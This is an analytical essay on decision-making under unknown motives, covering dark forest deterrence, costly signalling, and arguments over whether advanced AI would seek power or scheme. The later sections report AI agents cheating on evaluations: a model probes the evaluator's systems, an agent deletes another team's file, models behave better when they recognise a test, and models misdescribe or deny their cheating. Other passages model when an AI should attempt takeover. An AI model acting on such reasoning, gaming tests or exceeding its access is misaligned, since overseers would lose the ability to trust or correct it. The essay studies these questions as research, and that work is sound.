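To escape punishment, an attacker has to find every important target, hit them all hard enough, permanently destroy the ability to retaliate, and have no capable witnesses who want to intervene. If it is 95% sure of each condition, the chance of punishment is

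1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%.

At 90% it is 34%. To reduce it to 1%, the attacker would have to be about 99.75% sure of each.

Such certainty is hard to get across interstellar distances. If the galaxy held a million evenly spaced civilizations, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart, and information about a target would be at least 400 years old when the attack arrived. Survivors could also rebuild. Growing by 1% a year, 5,000 people would become seven billion in about 1,400 years (Korhonen calculates just over 700), which is a short time for an attacker who wants permanent safety. A target that looks primitive might also be a decoy that a stronger civilization has set up to expose aggressors.

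We can add retaliation to the first-strike model. Let r be the probability that a peaceful target which survives our attack then destroys us. A hostile one would have tried anyway, so only peaceful targets add to the cost:

h × s × L > C + e × L + (1 − h)(1 − s) × r × L.

In the case with few neighbours, the last term is 9% of L if r is 100%. The total loss from striking rises from 1.1% to 10.1% of L, which is more than the 9% that the strike avoids. If r is 50%, the total is 5.6% of L, and striking is still the better choice.

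Deterrence is therefore weaker than Korhonen's percentages suggest. An 18.5% chance of punishment looks too high to a civilization that feels fairly safe, but one that sees a 50% chance of being destroyed by its neighbour might accept the risk. The formula also assumes that every failed attack is punished, but some survivors might never discover who attacked them. Korhonen concedes that ideological attackers might ignore the danger, and compares hostile listeners today with the United States before the first Soviet bomb in 1949. Such listeners could probably destroy us now, but every year brings us closer to being able to hit back, so the prospect of retaliation that might deter them also gives them a reason to attack soon.

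Jebari and Asker are more optimistic in a 2024 article that Dam also examines. They argue that if we found one civilization nearby, there would probably be many more, and something must be stopping them from attacking us. This argument has the same weakness as an appeal to the record of nuclear peace, because only survivors can make either one.

### A comet as a possible hunter

In July 2025, astronomers discovered 3I/ATLAS, the third known interstellar object to enter the solar system. Hibberd, Crowl and Loeb (2025), in *Is the Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Alien Technology?*, considered whether it might be a spacecraft. If it was friendly, humanity could simply welcome it. They thought a hostile spacecraft would be more likely under the dark forest hypothesis, which would explain why searches for extraterrestrials have found nothing.

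They listed several oddities. The object's orbit lay within about 5° of the plane of Earth's orbit, and they put the chance of this at 0.2%. They put the chance of its passing as close as it did to Venus, Mars and Jupiter at 0.005% or less. On 29 October, when it would be closest to the Sun and a braking manoeuvre would be most efficient, it would be behind the Sun as seen from Earth. If it was an asteroid, it was about 20 kilometres wide, which is improbably large, and nobody had yet detected gas that would show it was a comet. They predicted that a visit or attack would reach Earth between 21 November and 5 December 2025.

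The same paper calls the analysis "largely a pedagogical exercise" and says the object is by far most likely natural. *The Loeb Scale* (2025) nevertheless rates 3I/ATLAS a 4 for its anomalies, compared with 0 for the interstellar comet Borisov.

Other astronomers were more skeptical. *Breakthrough Listen Observations of 3I/ATLAS with the Green Bank Telescope* (2025) describes a mostly typical comet, with a cloud of gas and dust around its nucleus. That largely answers the puzzle about size, since the solid part of a comet is much smaller than the cloud. The observers searched for artificial radio signals from the object and found no credible ones, and no visit occurred on the predicted dates.

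The small probabilities were less impressive than they looked, because Hibberd and colleagues chose which coincidences to count after seeing the orbit. They acknowledge that people find patterns in chance events and that three objects are a very small sample. The appeal to the dark forest was also weak, because an empty galaxy would be just as silent, and in an empty galaxy the object could only be natural. The object entered the solar system at about 60 kilometres a second, and at that speed it would take 5,000 years to travel one light year. Even if it came from the nearest star, it would have set out more than 20,000 years ago, long before humans had any technology that another civilization might fear.

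### Naudé's case for faster AI

Naudé draws a different practical conclusion from the hypothesis and suggests that speeding up AI development may be a wise precaution. The argument is that any civilization much older than ours has probably become, or been replaced by, an artificial general intelligence, and a dark forest gives it a reason to destroy us. Making our own AI safe wouldn't protect us from an alien one, and we would need advanced AI to detect such an attacker and defend ourselves.

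This is the second form of the symmetry objection, that caution is as risky as action. But the danger from AI might arrive much sooner than the danger from aliens. Naudé cites an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that we will meet an expanding alien civilization in about 500 million years. Delaying AI by a century to make it safer would take one five-millionth of that time. A hostile civilization that has already noticed us could arrive sooner, but nobody knows whether a few decades of faster progress would be enough to stop it.

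Hurrying could also make an attack more likely, since sudden technological growth is one thing Liu's hunters fear. Naudé quotes Baum and colleagues' warning that humanity shouldn't look like a rapidly expanding civilization, but applies the warning only to how we present ourselves. Naudé also acknowledges that the scenario may project human habits onto artificial minds, which might prefer to cooperate with one another or keep apart.

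### Can rivals learn each other's motives?

The chain of suspicion depends on civilizations being unable to find out what others want. Political scientists disagree about whether states can find this out about each other. Sebastian Rosato argues in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (International Security, 2015) that great powers can never be confident that a rival is peaceful, because only a few leaders know a state's plans and they can lie about them. He adds that a state's goals are a poor guide to its intentions, because a state that wants only security may decide to get it by eliminating its rivals.

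Rosato thinks a state's behaviour also reveals little about its intentions. States rarely disarm enough to prove they are peaceful, because doing so would leave them vulnerable. Buying only defensive weapons doesn't prove it either, because it is hard to agree on which weapons are defensive, as the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 found. Joining international institutions reveals little because powerful states can break their rules. Aggressive states pretend to be peaceful, and peaceful ones sometimes pretend to be aggressive to deter attackers. Even if a state could read its rival's intentions, new leaders or circumstances might change them.

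Rosato concludes that the United States and China will compete intensely and risk war if China keeps rising. This is a much weaker conclusion than Liu's. States that distrust each other usually build weapons and alliances without striking first, partly because they can't expect to get away with it.

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that a trustworthy state can sometimes prove itself through a costly signal, a gesture that an untrustworthy state wouldn't find worth making. He gives the example of the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) replied directly to Rosato in *Correspondence*. In a more recent book, Rosato disputes the Soviet example and maintains that the two superpowers still mistrusted each other at the end of the Cold War.

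### When a gesture separates the two types

A gesture identifies trustworthy parties if it costs them less than they gain from being trusted, while costing hostile parties more than they would gain. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out a version of Kydd's model that lets us calculate when this happens. Two parties each choose whether to cooperate:

| What happens | Payoff to a benign party | Payoff to a hostile party |
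|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects and the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the other defects | −1 | −1 |

The two parties play two rounds. The second round uses the payoffs in the table, and the first uses those payoffs multiplied by α, so a small α makes the first round a low-stakes test. Each party initially assigns probability t to the other being benign.

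Suppose everyone expects benign parties to cooperate in the first round and hostile parties to defect. A benign party that cooperates earns α(3t − 1) on average in the first round. It then earns 2t in the second, when benign parties have recognised each other. If it defects, it earns αt and then nothing, because the other side takes it for hostile. When t is below 1/2, cooperating is at least as good if

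α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t).

A hostile party that defects at once earns 2αt and then nothing. If it pretends to be benign, it earns α(2t − 1) in the first round and 2t from betraying its partner in the second. It prefers to reveal itself if 2αt is at least α(2t − 1) + 2t, which simplifies to

α ≥ 2t.

The gesture therefore distinguishes benign from hostile parties when α lies between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t). At lower stakes, hostile parties are willing to fake cooperation, and at higher stakes, benign parties won't risk the gesture. The upper limit is always above the lower one, which is why Kydd holds that two benign states can reassure each other however distrustful they are at first.

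But the range becomes extremely narrow when trust is low. At t = 25%, α can be anything from 0.5 to 1. At 10% it has to be between 0.2 and 0.25, and at 1% between 0.02 and about 0.0204. Leaders could hardly choose stakes so precisely. Some realists call this a "Goldilocks problem", and the arithmetic supports them more than the claim that a suitable gesture always exists would suggest.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model in a laboratory. As predicted, benign players recognised each other best when the first-round stakes were intermediate. But they cooperated less often than the model implies, even the most credible gestures left considerable doubt, and low initial trust made cooperation much harder. The results support Kydd's account of how reassurance works, but also Rosato's view that it often fails.

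The model has another stable outcome, in which everyone defects in both rounds whatever their motives. Kydd sets it aside because trusting players would have no reason to choose it. Two civilizations that have never communicated might be unable to avoid it. They may also have no low-stakes first round, since even a short greeting can reveal a planet's position.

### Gestures from a much stronger party

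A large power gap makes reassurance harder still, because a strong party may lose nothing when a weak one defects. Replace the −1 in the table with 0 for the strong party only. If it is hostile and pretends to be benign, it now earns αt in the first round and 2t in the second, compared with 2αt for defecting at once. It reveals itself only if 2αt is at least αt + 2t, which means

α ≥ 2.

The first round would have to matter twice as much as the second, so small concessions would not be enough of a test. The weak party can still lose, and by the earlier formula it will accept stakes that high only if its trust, t, is at least 1/3. If t is lower, the weak party has no suitable test, and Kydd's reassuring result no longer holds.

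The exact thresholds depend on the payoffs, but the problem is general. The presents Portman sent back to North Sentinel cost the British almost nothing, so they were hardly evidence of good intentions. India's decision to stay away since 1997 is better evidence, because India could have taken the island at any time. Yet restraint is convincing only if the strong party is giving up something it wants, because an indifferent agent may also leave us alone until it finds a use for what we have.

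A strong party that wants to be trusted can make itself vulnerable, for example by giving the weaker party a weapon that could seriously hurt it, or it can permanently give up some of its power. *Sophons, Wallfacers, Swordholders, and the Cosmic Safety Notice* (Whitman Cobb, 2021) discusses an example of the latter from Liu's trilogy, the "cosmic safety notice", in which a civilization permanently slows the speed of light around its star so that nobody can ever leave. This confinement would be unbearable for a conqueror but perhaps acceptable to a civilization that only wanted to survive. It would also address Rosato's worry about future intentions, because the civilization would stay harmless even if its motives changed.

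## Advanced AI whose goals are unknown

A civilization in the dark forest can't choose its neighbours' goals. AI developers have a better chance of choosing their systems' goals, because they train the systems and can test them before handing over much power. Some researchers still expect the first superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, to kill everyone. *Are you just pessimistic?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, summarizes their reasoning. Researchers are trying to build superintelligence and will probably succeed at some point. Current methods give them very little control over the goals such a system will have, and most of the many goals it could have would be bad for us.

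### The case for pessimism

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence doesn't determine goals. As the philosopher Gallow explains in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), an AI could have any degree of intelligence and want only to make paperclips or dance the Macarena. If this is right, we can't rely on a very intelligent system to want what is good for us.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that the same means are useful for many different goals. Steve Omohundro and Bostrom list survival, keeping one's present goals, self-improvement, better technology and more resources. A system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi can calculate more of them if nobody switches it off or changes its goal, and if it has more computers. It could therefore come into conflict with people without being hostile to them.

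Yudkowsky and Soares add that very few goals leave room for humans. They compare a good outcome with the prediction that in 200 years there will be exactly eight whales, all purple. Anyone can invent stories that end this way, but the outcome is so specific that it won't happen unless something powerful is aiming for it. The comparison works only if nothing powerful is aiming for human survival. AI developers are trying to bring it about, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that their methods hardly work.

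Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, considers a system that is completely indifferent to us and gives several reasons why it would still kill us:

- Plants, animals and people contain energy that would let it work a little faster. It doesn't have to choose between this energy and the Sun's, and will take both if living things yield more energy than it costs to harvest them.
- If it encloses the Sun to collect the light, the Earth freezes.
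- People who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a serious rival. Killing them is easier than watching them forever.

Horses became much rarer after the invention of the car, and Soares thinks the remaining ones survive because people like having them around. We would be safe with a system that liked having us around more than anything it could make from our atoms.

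One commenter objected that sparing us would cost a superintelligence almost nothing, perhaps between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Let k be the share of its resources that it gives up by sparing us, and w the share it is willing to give up. It spares us if

w > k.

For an indifferent system, w is zero, so it kills us however small k is. But if k is one in a trillion, even a very faint preference for or against our survival is enough to decide whether we live. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and humanity spends far more than that on protecting species most people never think about.

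The commenter put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people nearer to 50% than to 99%, and considered even 10% unacceptable. The main reasons, ahead of indifference, were that rival AI systems at war might need resources quickly and that killing people might be the easiest way for a fairly weak system to win.

Soares answered that the post was only about complete indifference, and that making a system care about us even slightly is almost as hard as giving it exactly the goals we want. A system that cared about something like humans might also replace us with an imitation it preferred. These are reasons to doubt that w is above k, but they are claims about what the system will want, and we can't conclude that w is zero just because we don't know the system's goals.

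### What ignorance contributes

Several steps in the pessimistic case need more than ignorance:

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| We can't predict the system's goals | Ignorance: developers have little control over them |
| It will want far more resources than it has | A claim about what most goals require |
| It will give our survival no weight | A claim about its goals |
| It will succeed if it acts against us | A claim about the power gap |

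Someone who rejects the second and third claims can still make the precautionary argument. Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely on it, because they think disaster is much more likely than not. But they add that anyone who puts the chance at 50% has more than enough reason to support an aggressive international response.

At 50%, refusing is better whenever the loss L is larger than the gain G. Bostrom's life-expectancy model still favours building superintelligence at that risk, mainly because it counts only people now alive. Two people who agree about the system's motives could therefore disagree about whether to build it because only one of them counts future generations.

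### Counting goals

The claim that an advanced AI with unknown goals probably has harmful ones often rests on a counting argument. If there are many more harmful goals than safe ones, and nothing makes training favour the safe ones, training will probably produce a harmful one.

Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, used a version of this argument in a report on scheming, in which a system pretends to share its developers' aims until it can pursue its own. He reasoned that only fairly specific goals would make a system behave well in training without pretending, while almost any long-term goal could give a schemer a reason to behave well. More possible goals are therefore compatible with scheming than with sincere good behaviour.

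Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn, only memorise their training examples and fail on new ones. Researchers trained one network to add two four-digit numbers using only 992 of the 100 million possible problems. For every other problem, a function that fits the training examples could give any of 19,999 answers, so a function picked at random from those that fit would get about one new problem in 20,000 right. By this reasoning the network should fail, but in practice such networks learn to add.

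Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced neural networks that were almost perfect on their training data but no better than chance on new data. Some of these were quite similar to the networks that result from ordinary training, yet ordinary training does not lead to them.

Belrose and Pope conclude that counting arguments misuse the principle of indifference, because training doesn't pick networks at random and the principle gives different answers depending on how we sort the possibilities. They put the chance that scheming will arise by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less. If scheming were the only danger, this estimate would settle whether precaution is justified for someone whose break-even probability is 1%, but not for someone who thinks the loss is 9,999 times the gain, because their threshold is 0.01%.

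Some commenters on the essay defended counting by pointing out that many more settings of a network's parameters produce a simple function than a complicated one. Someone who counts settings instead of functions should therefore expect the network to learn to add. The simplest goals may still be harmful, so counting settings doesn't show that the network is safe. One commenter added that all goals are compatible with good behaviour in training, because a capable system with any long-term goal can do best by giving the right answers until training ends.

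Whether training can remove harmful goals depends on how many systems would pretend to be safe. Suppose only one possible system in a million is safe, and each test we run catches half of the remaining unsafe ones. After 20 tests, there is about one unsafe system left for every safe one, and after 30 there is about one for every thousand safe ones. Testing can therefore work even when safe systems are very rare. But if one unsafe system in a thousand recognises the tests and pretends to be safe, there will be a thousand pretenders left for every safe system, however many tests we run.

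Ordinary mistakes in an AI system's goals can be easy to fix. In a 2023 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a system played a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training games corrected this. The system wasn't pretending, so its behavior in those games showed whether it was looking for the coin or just running to the right.

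Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces hidden goals that a system could disguise. They regard goals as a way of describing patterns in behaviour, so training that shapes the behaviour also shapes the goals. This is plausible for systems that mostly imitate their training data. It is less convincing for a system that makes long-term plans and understands how its developers would react to them, because its good behaviour could have more than one explanation. A defender of the counting argument conceded that it gives negligible evidence of disaster if we have other reasons to rule out such scheming.

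### A chord drawn at random

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates the trouble with indifference by a puzzle known as Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we choose it:

| How to choose the chord | Chance that it is longer |
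|---|---|
| Join two random points on the circle | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point on a random radius and draw the chord at right angles to it | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint | 1/4 |

"At random" has no definite meaning here until somebody specifies a method. Likewise, the proportion of AI systems with harmful goals depends on whether we count descriptions of goals, settings of a network or something else. The post recommends studying how training selects systems, and cautions against confident predictions of either success or disaster.

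A commenter replied that friendly goals make up a tiny share of the total on almost any reasonable method of counting. Bertrand's answers, by contrast, differ only by a factor of two. The post's author answered that only a tiny fraction of the possible DNA sequences for a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet selection can produce legs quite easily. We don't know how hard it is to make training select for not killing us.

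This is a good answer to anyone who treats the count as a forecast, but it doesn't show that developers have found the right kind of selection. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, and one commenter who defends counting doesn't put much weight on it. In the commenter's admittedly made-up figures, a random superintelligent network has almost no chance of being friendly, training on text raises the chance to about 20%, and further training raises it to perhaps 50%. If so, the dispute is mostly about what training does.

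### Agents with random desires

Gallow grants the pessimists that a superintelligence will have desires and that, unless it is carefully designed, we should treat those desires as random. The question is then whether such an agent would probably seek survival, resources and power.

Gallow assigns each possible outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. We expect the same number on average for every outcome, consider numbers above and below that average equally likely, and can't use one number to predict the others. The agent may also care about what it did to reach an outcome, so Gallow treats the results of different acts as different outcomes.

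Under these assumptions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. With three or more acts, or a series of decisions, some biases appear. The agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In one example with three acts, it chooses them with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%. It also tends to keep its present desires in many simple decisions, and to choose acts that give it more choices later.

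A simple game illustrates the preference for more choices. Each day the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes and each is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, it takes the first one only 10% of the time.

But the option that leads to more choices isn't always the safer one. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an agent that can end a game safely or play a round of Russian roulette. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Since playing can lead to more choices, an agent with random desires will often prefer it to the safe option. Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources, and concludes that instrumental convergence gives only weak support to the prediction of catastrophe. Gallow calls for research into what AI systems will want.

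*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the claim that agents tend to keep their goals, arguing that means-end rationality doesn't require them to.

Gallow's assumption that desires for different outcomes are independent is doubtful, because real goals usually treat similar outcomes alike. A system that wants paperclips will like almost every world with a lot of them. Comparing acts two at a time can also hide a pattern. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally likely to be the best, and 990 of them begin with acquiring more computers. Given any two of these plans, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, but there is a 99% chance that its favourite begins that way. Gallow's result is therefore compatible with instrumental convergence if most good plans share a first step.

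### When does power help?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds more truth in the pessimists' claim. Tarsney defines an agent's power as the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes, and assumes that the agent always maximises its expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The agent's goals are random, meaning that we have no reason to think it prefers one outcome to another and can't rule out any set of preferences except indifference between all outcomes.

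Four ways of comparing a stronger position with a weaker one give different results:

| What the stronger position offers | How likely a random agent is to choose it |
|---|---|
| Every option the weaker one offers, and others | More likely than the weaker one |
| Every option the weaker one offers, with room to improve on each of them in any direction | Certain |
| A matching set of options for different outcomes, and others | At least as likely as the weaker one |
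| A matching set of options for different outcomes, with room to improve on each | More likely than the weaker one |

Money and computing power roughly fit the second row if they help with almost any goal. Survival fits the first row, because an agent that stays alive can usually get the same result as if it had died, by doing nothing.

Tarsney and Gallow reach different conclusions partly because they describe outcomes differently. Tarsney allows a powerful agent to reach the same outcome as a weak one. In Gallow's model, gaining power and then doing nothing leads to a different outcome from never gaining it, and the agent might dislike the difference. Tarsney also admits that real choices almost always close off something, so few fit the first two rows exactly.

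No complete ranking of positions by power can predict what every kind of random agent will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The agent's chance of a good outcome depends on how demanding it is:

| Agent | Rules out one outcome | Makes one outcome likelier |
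|---|---|---|
| Thinks only one outcome is bad | 100% | 92% |
| Thinks only one outcome is good | 11% | 25% |

The easily satisfied agent prefers the first position and the demanding agent prefers the second. Unless we know which kind of agent we face, we can't rank the positions by power in a way that predicts which one it will choose.

Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, avoids this problem because no agent could do better with less. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. But the agent also has to consider the risk of failure. If absolute power is worth 1 to it, failure 0 and its present prospects v, it should try to take over when its chance of success s satisfies

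s > v.

An agent with v = 0.95 should try only if it is more than 95% sure to succeed, whereas one with v = 0.1 should try if it is more than 10% sure. The danger therefore grows as systems become more capable, and it is smaller if they already expect to get most of what they want.

Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems are random or that anyone knows how hard it is to give them good ones. An agent might dislike seeking power, or could sometimes gain it without taking it from anyone else. Still, Tarsney thinks a 50% chance that the first superintelligence would seek power is more than enough reason to worry.

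### From useful power to catastrophe

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that pessimists about AI need a much stronger claim than that power is useful. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. To predict catastrophe, pessimists must show that AI systems will want power so much, or care about people so little, that they would be willing to permanently disempower humanity to get it.

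AI systems sometimes learn the wrong goal. One agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when there were many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that none of their mistakes comes close to the degree of misalignment the argument requires.

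Thorstad also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This answers the old worry that a machine would take its instructions too literally, but it is weak evidence about motives, because a system can know what people consider wrong and do it anyway. The UK's AI Security Institute has since observed models that consider whether an action would be cheating and then go ahead (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, 2026).

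*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists other gaps in the case for catastrophe, some of which Grace thinks defenders of the case may be able to fill. One gap concerns what it means to have a goal. A system could plan and forecast like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, without looking for every possible way to increase profits. Customers might prefer such a system, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Grace imagined a market in which most AI systems had no goals in the outside world. Developers have since released many AI agents, which narrows this gap, but an agent that completes a task for a user may have no goal beyond that task.

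Grace also doubts that an AI system's values have to match ours exactly. People's values differ too, and a system whose values fell within the human range might be no worse than having a stranger in charge. Programs that learn to draw faces from photographs rarely leave out the nose, so perhaps programs that learn values from examples won't leave out anything essential. But learning what people value is different from valuing it, and Grace accepts that the comparison fails if training produces a system that only pretends to have the right values.

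The system's time horizon matters as well. A system whose only goal is to win a timed game of chess would waste time by acquiring resources first. A system has a reason to take over the world only if its goals extend far enough into the future to make the effort worthwhile. Grace isn't sure that developers will want such systems or that training will produce them by accident.

Finally, Grace questions the power gap between AI and people. A genius in the Stone Age struggled to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of that difference comes from what societies have learned and built together. An AI system slightly smarter than one person therefore shouldn't be able to outdo the 100,000 people who worked on the Manhattan Project. This is a good reason to doubt that one such system would suddenly take over. The argument is less reassuring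 about many systems that share what they learn, and Grace expects AI to be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating.

### Living with agents that want something else

Agents with conflicting goals often reach an arrangement that lets them all survive. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that a state can seek power without destroying its competitors, since it may care at least a little about people in other countries. Grace notes that dangerous people mostly obey the law because breaking it isn't in their interest, and that elephants don't rule gnats despite being far more intelligent.

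A simple model of bargaining shows when to expect such an arrangement. Suppose humans and an AI system want the same resources. The system would win a fight for all of them with probability q, and fighting would cost it a share c. It expects q − c from fighting, so it will accept peace if humans keep no more than

1 − q + c.

If q is 60% and c is 10%, humans can keep up to half. If q is 99.9% and c is 0.1%, they can keep only 0.2%. Even 0.2% of the solar system would be plenty, but the AI could demand a new bargain whenever it became stronger, and humans would have no way to hold it to the old one.

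The argument from equilibrium is therefore most convincing before the power gap becomes very large. An arrangement between several AI systems might also leave humans out. Brazil and its neighbours have long been at peace, but loggers still enter the forests where uncontacted peoples live. Soares's commenter thinks that if the AI systems fought instead, the conflict would be the most likely cause of human deaths after a takeover.

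### What tests show about current systems

People can observe AI systems far more closely than gods or extraterrestrials. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave in its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the results of 25 scenarios.

In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports cheating rates from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, achieving a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system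 deleted a large file that another team was still using.

Such large differences count against the claim that developers have no influence over how their systems behave. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to attempt to cheat more or less on its cybersecurity tasks, and it infers that training methods matter a great deal. The finding is encouraging because it suggests that greater capability doesn't automatically bring worse conduct.

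Other findings are less reassuring. Every model AISI examined tried to cheat at least sometimes. When a configuration error made one model's task impossible, the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they didn't reliably admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

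AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying an intention to deceive, and some models may have misunderstood what the rules allowed, so a cheating rate doesn't measure malice. But the agent that deleted the other team's file did damage simply because the file was in its way, and a far stronger indifferent agent could harm people for the same reason.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that cheating on small tasks predicts worse behavior. Thorstad's bank example suggests otherwise, because many people who bend minor rules would never commit a serious crime. The tests can't show which view is right, since they don't include situations in which a model could gain power over everyone.

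### Behaviour under test and behaviour with power

A system that knows it is being tested can behave better than it otherwise would. In November 2026, peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* described a small experiment in which two Anthropic models each faced a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark for measuring agents' behaviour.

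| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line hardly affected the older model but reduced the newer one's cheating by about four fifths. On a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as the next best model. However, it misdescribed some of its solutions, and peralice at first mistook those cases for grader errors.

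The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results tentative. The drop may also have an innocent explanation, since the model may simply have taken the line as a sign that its conduct mattered. Either way, good behaviour in a test that a model can recognise is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. If harmful and harmless systems would both pass, passing is no more informative than a promise from a god who might be lying.

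Even a system that never pretends may behave differently once it is stronger. By Tarsney's reasoning, a system should try to take over only if its chance of success is higher than the value of its present prospects. For a weak system, that chance is close to zero, so it has no reason to try, whatever its goals are. We therefore can't infer from its restraint what it would do with a 90% chance. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help much. If a model behaved perfectly in 1,000 runs, we could be fairly confident that its rate of misconduct in such runs was below 0.3%, but we would have no figure for a situation that none of the runs resembled.

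*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for offering no theory that data could refute and for relying on an analogy with evolution instead of evidence. This is a reasonable objection to near-certainty about disaster. It is a weaker objection to the precautionary argument, because if nobody can check what a far stronger system would do until it exists, we have to decide without knowing its motives.

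However, a defender of precaution who dismisses every test faces the overreach objection, because no evidence could then justify building a stronger system, even one that would save many lives. To answer it, the defender has to say which results would justify building one. One possibility is to give systems power gradually and watch how they use it, much as two wary states might begin with a low-stakes exchange. An AI system with short-term goals would probably reveal them early, because it would gain little by waiting. But a patient system might cooperate at every stage until it had enough power to stop cooperating.

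## Whether the argument also applies to powerful humans and to AI's own choices

An AI system that cooperates until it is strong enough to stop poses much the same risk as an ambitious general or heirs waiting for their inheritance. Robin Hanson thinks people accept this risk from other humans but refuse it from machines mainly because machines are unlike them. If he is right, the overreach objection applies, and anyone who fears AI because its motives are unknown should fear their own descendants for the same reason.

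### Hanson's charge of partiality

In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson tries to explain why debates about AI so rarely change anyone's mind. He cites a study in which the median AI expert gave a 3.9% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of prediction, gave 0.38%. If building advanced AI is worth the risk only when the chance of catastrophe is below 1%, the expert should refuse to build it and the superforecaster should go ahead. Hanson had heard that the two groups also discussed nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and climate change, and that AI was the only topic on which they remained so far apart after long discussion.

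Hanson's explanation is that some people "other" AI more than others do. People who feel strongly that humans are "us" tend to expect AI systems to be selfish, deceptive and good at plotting together, and to give the systems' experiences less moral weight. Hanson treats the correlation between these opinions as evidence that partiality is behind them. But even someone without any prejudice would expect AI to deceive us if they were persuaded it will have alien goals, and Hanson allows that causation can run both ways. Partiality would better explain the low moral weight, but Carlsmith points out in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* that leading pessimists such as Yudkowsky are generally happy to care about the welfare of conscious machines.

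Hanson also objects to arguing from ignorance. In an essay quoted in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Panickssery, 2023), he wrote that our fears "expand to fill the vacuum" left by what we don't know about future AI. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he describes the pessimists' main argument as a mere logical possibility, which nobody can disprove, that an AI might suddenly become both far more capable and murderous. Carlsmith, in *Deep atheism and AI risk*, partly agrees, arguing that because vigilance uses up resources, the bare possibility of danger doesn't justify it.

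Hanson's main contribution is to compare AI with future humans. Human values have changed enormously over history, and he expects them to change faster in future, even without AI. Our descendants might deceive older generations and then revolt, taking their property or even their lives. Even if they stay peaceful, they will take over the positions of power. Yet few people want to restrict their descendants as tightly as the pessimists want to restrict AI.

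Hanson imagines somebody who wants to keep everyone on Earth. This person argues that space is much bigger, so people who settle there will eventually dominate and might kill everyone who stayed behind. Hanson thinks we should reject this reasoning. He considers AI systems our descendants too, spreading into the space of possible minds and taking much of our culture with them. The comparison depends on that last claim, because space settlers would start out as ordinary people, whereas the pessimists doubt that AI systems will inherit anything we care about.

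### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's charge roughly like this:

1. People fear future AI systems much more than future humans. They think AI systems are more likely to kill people and overthrow governments, and more likely to want a future with almost no value in it.
2. In fact, AI systems are no more likely to do or want these things.
3. So the greater fear is arbitrary partiality towards our own group.

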